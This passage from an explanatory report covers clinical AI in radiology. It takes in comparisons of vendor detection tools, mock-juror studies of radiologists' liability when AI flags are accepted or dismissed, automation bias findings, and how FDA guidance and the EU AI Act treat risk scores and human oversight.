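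The pattern was reversed for collapsed lungs. Tool B found 17 of the 20 visible cases and tool A found 12, but only 4% of tool B's flags were correct, compared with 38% of tool A's. A higher threshold might have removed many of tool B's false alarms, but the hospital could not set one. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues could not disclose the vendors' names or the software versions, so other hospitals cannot use the results to choose between the products.

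### How mock jurors judge a missed diagnosis

The review *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of the Society of Breast Imaging in which over 52% of respondents named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In a survey by the European Society of Radiology, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. Neither result shows what kind of display or threshold radiologists would prefer.

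Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues tested how the public would assign blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, which appeared in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and one against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest.

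The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist had used an AI tool that either detected the abnormality or missed it, and some participants also learned the tool's error rates. The results below are for the brain bleed.

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
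| The tool also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The tool also missed the bleed, with its error rate given | about 33% |
| The tool found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of a tool's negative results that are wrong. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right, and that once they learn it makes mistakes, they become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. That cannot fully explain the third row, in which the radiologist and the tool agreed. Perhaps participants concluded that if a tool that seldom misses bleeds had missed this one, it must have been hard to see.

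*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* (2026), a follow-up experiment, tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects whether people side with the patient. Its 282 participants read about the same missed brain bleed, which the tool had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the tool's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the tool and then again with it, 52.9% did, close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when there was no tool.

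The difference could come from the order of the readings or from their number, because reading a scan twice looks more careful. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that the researchers want hospitals to weigh the extra time a second reading takes against the legal protection. Nobody knows whether a double reading would help a radiologist when the tool had missed the abnormality too, according to AJMC (2026).

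Both experiments used short written cases. In a real trial, jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case together, so the percentages do not predict how often radiologists would lose. The differences between versions are better evidence, because each participant read a randomly assigned version.

### Whether fear of blame changes decisions

These verdicts give radiologists a reason to accept flags they would otherwise dismiss. Participants sided with the patient about 1.5 times as often when the tool had detected the bleed as when it had missed it. Suppose a clinician's threshold probability is normally 5% and, because of this difference, a miss after a dismissed flag matters 1.5 times as much to them. Their threshold probability for flagged patients then falls to 3.4%. A clinician who thinks mainly of the patient would lower the threshold less, because a miss harms the patient equally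 whether or not the tool flagged the scan.

The tool's threshold affects how many missed diagnoses follow a correct flag. In the invented hospital, clinicians miss 35 patients at the high threshold, 11 of whom the tool had flagged, and 38 at the low threshold, 27 of whom it had flagged. Lowering the threshold adds only three missed diagnoses, but it more than doubles the number that the tool had flagged, the kind jurors would judge most harshly. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals keep the tool's findings permanently with the images, where a patient's lawyer could find them.

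Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an earlier experiment on treatment decisions, in which 2,000 American adults read about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice. The legal scholars who ran it concluded that doctors who accept advice to give a non-standard treatment are probably safer from a lawsuit than many people think.

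The jury experiments did not show whether such incentives alter real diagnoses, because they did not observe clinicians. None of the trials or studies of routine use described earlier measured the effect of fear of lawsuits. Agarwal's group considered this fear as an explanation for how radiologists used displayed probabilities, but it did not fit the results.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays, radiologists raised false alarms in 51.4% of readings without AI and in 80.5% to 86.0% when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality. Misses also rose, from 2.7% without AI to between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality. Fear of dismissing a flag could explain the additional false alarms, but not the additional misses, because the AI had flagged nothing in those cases. The researchers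 suggest instead that people defer to a source they see as an authority.

A hospital could directly test whether fear of blame affects radiologists' decisions by randomly varying whether the flags they dismiss stay in the patient's record. If radiologists accepted more flags when dismissed ones stayed in the record, fear of blame would be a likely reason.

### How American rules treat a risk score

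Under a 2016 US law, some decision-support software does not count as a medical device. To be exempt, it must not analyse medical images or signals such as electrocardiograms. It must use ordinary medical information to offer recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for them independently. Software that is not exempt may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale.

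Tools that read mammograms, X-rays or electrocardiograms are therefore devices, whether they show a flag, a score or a probability. The form of the output affects this classification only for tools that work from other information in patients' records.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), a nonbinding guidance document on how the agency interprets the law, said that software could avoid regulation as a device by showing a ranked list of treatment options, which could count as a recommendation. Software that showed a "risk probability or risk score for a specific disease" could not, because FDA regarded that as a specific diagnostic output. The agency reasoned that clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information.

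FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in their legal commentary, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, that the new version omits the sentence about risk scores. FDA still says that software with a single specific output fails the test for offering recommendations. But it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other requirement. FDA applies this policy to several risk scores, although it is not obvious how a score that offers no options fits the policy's wording.

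| Software | 2022 text | January 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Device | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Does the same for the next 24 hours | Device | Device |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke from patient records | Device | Device |
| Marks abnormalities on an image | Device | Device |

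*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation for developers, gives another example of a score that FDA would leave alone, one that estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA has not said where it draws the line between 24 hours and these longer periods. A tool that predicts blood clots during a hospital stay could fall between the two. Gonzalez and Newberger also note that FDA can withdraw the policy, and warn that poorly validated risk scores could harm patients.

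In both versions, FDA assumes that clinicians can judge a recommendation for themselves if they have enough time and information. It recommends that developers describe in plain language the tool's inputs, its general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It does not specifically list the threshold or evidence of calibration. FDA also assumes that clinicians cannot judge a recommendation for themselves when a decision is urgent, because they have no time to consider anything else.

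In the 2022 version, FDA treated a single answer as a cause of automation bias in its own right. In the 2026 version, it dropped that statement and linked automation bias mainly to urgency, though it still considers how automated the software is. The new policy therefore assumes that a clinician with enough time can properly review a single risk estimate. FDA also advised developers in the 2026 version to avoid "information overload" by showing the most relevant information first and leaving further detail for those who want it.

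### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats many diagnostic tools as high-risk AI systems, a category that includes AI in medical devices that need an independent safety assessment. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system.

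Article 14 names automation bias and requires developers to provide the system in a way that enables users to remain aware that they may tend to rely too much on its output. It does not set a minimum sensitivity or specify who should choose the threshold or whether the output should be a probability or a flag. It is based on the assumption that a person who understands the system and knows about automation bias can recognise a wrong output and overrule it. Unlike the FDA's guidance, it makes no general exception for urgent decisions.

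These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.
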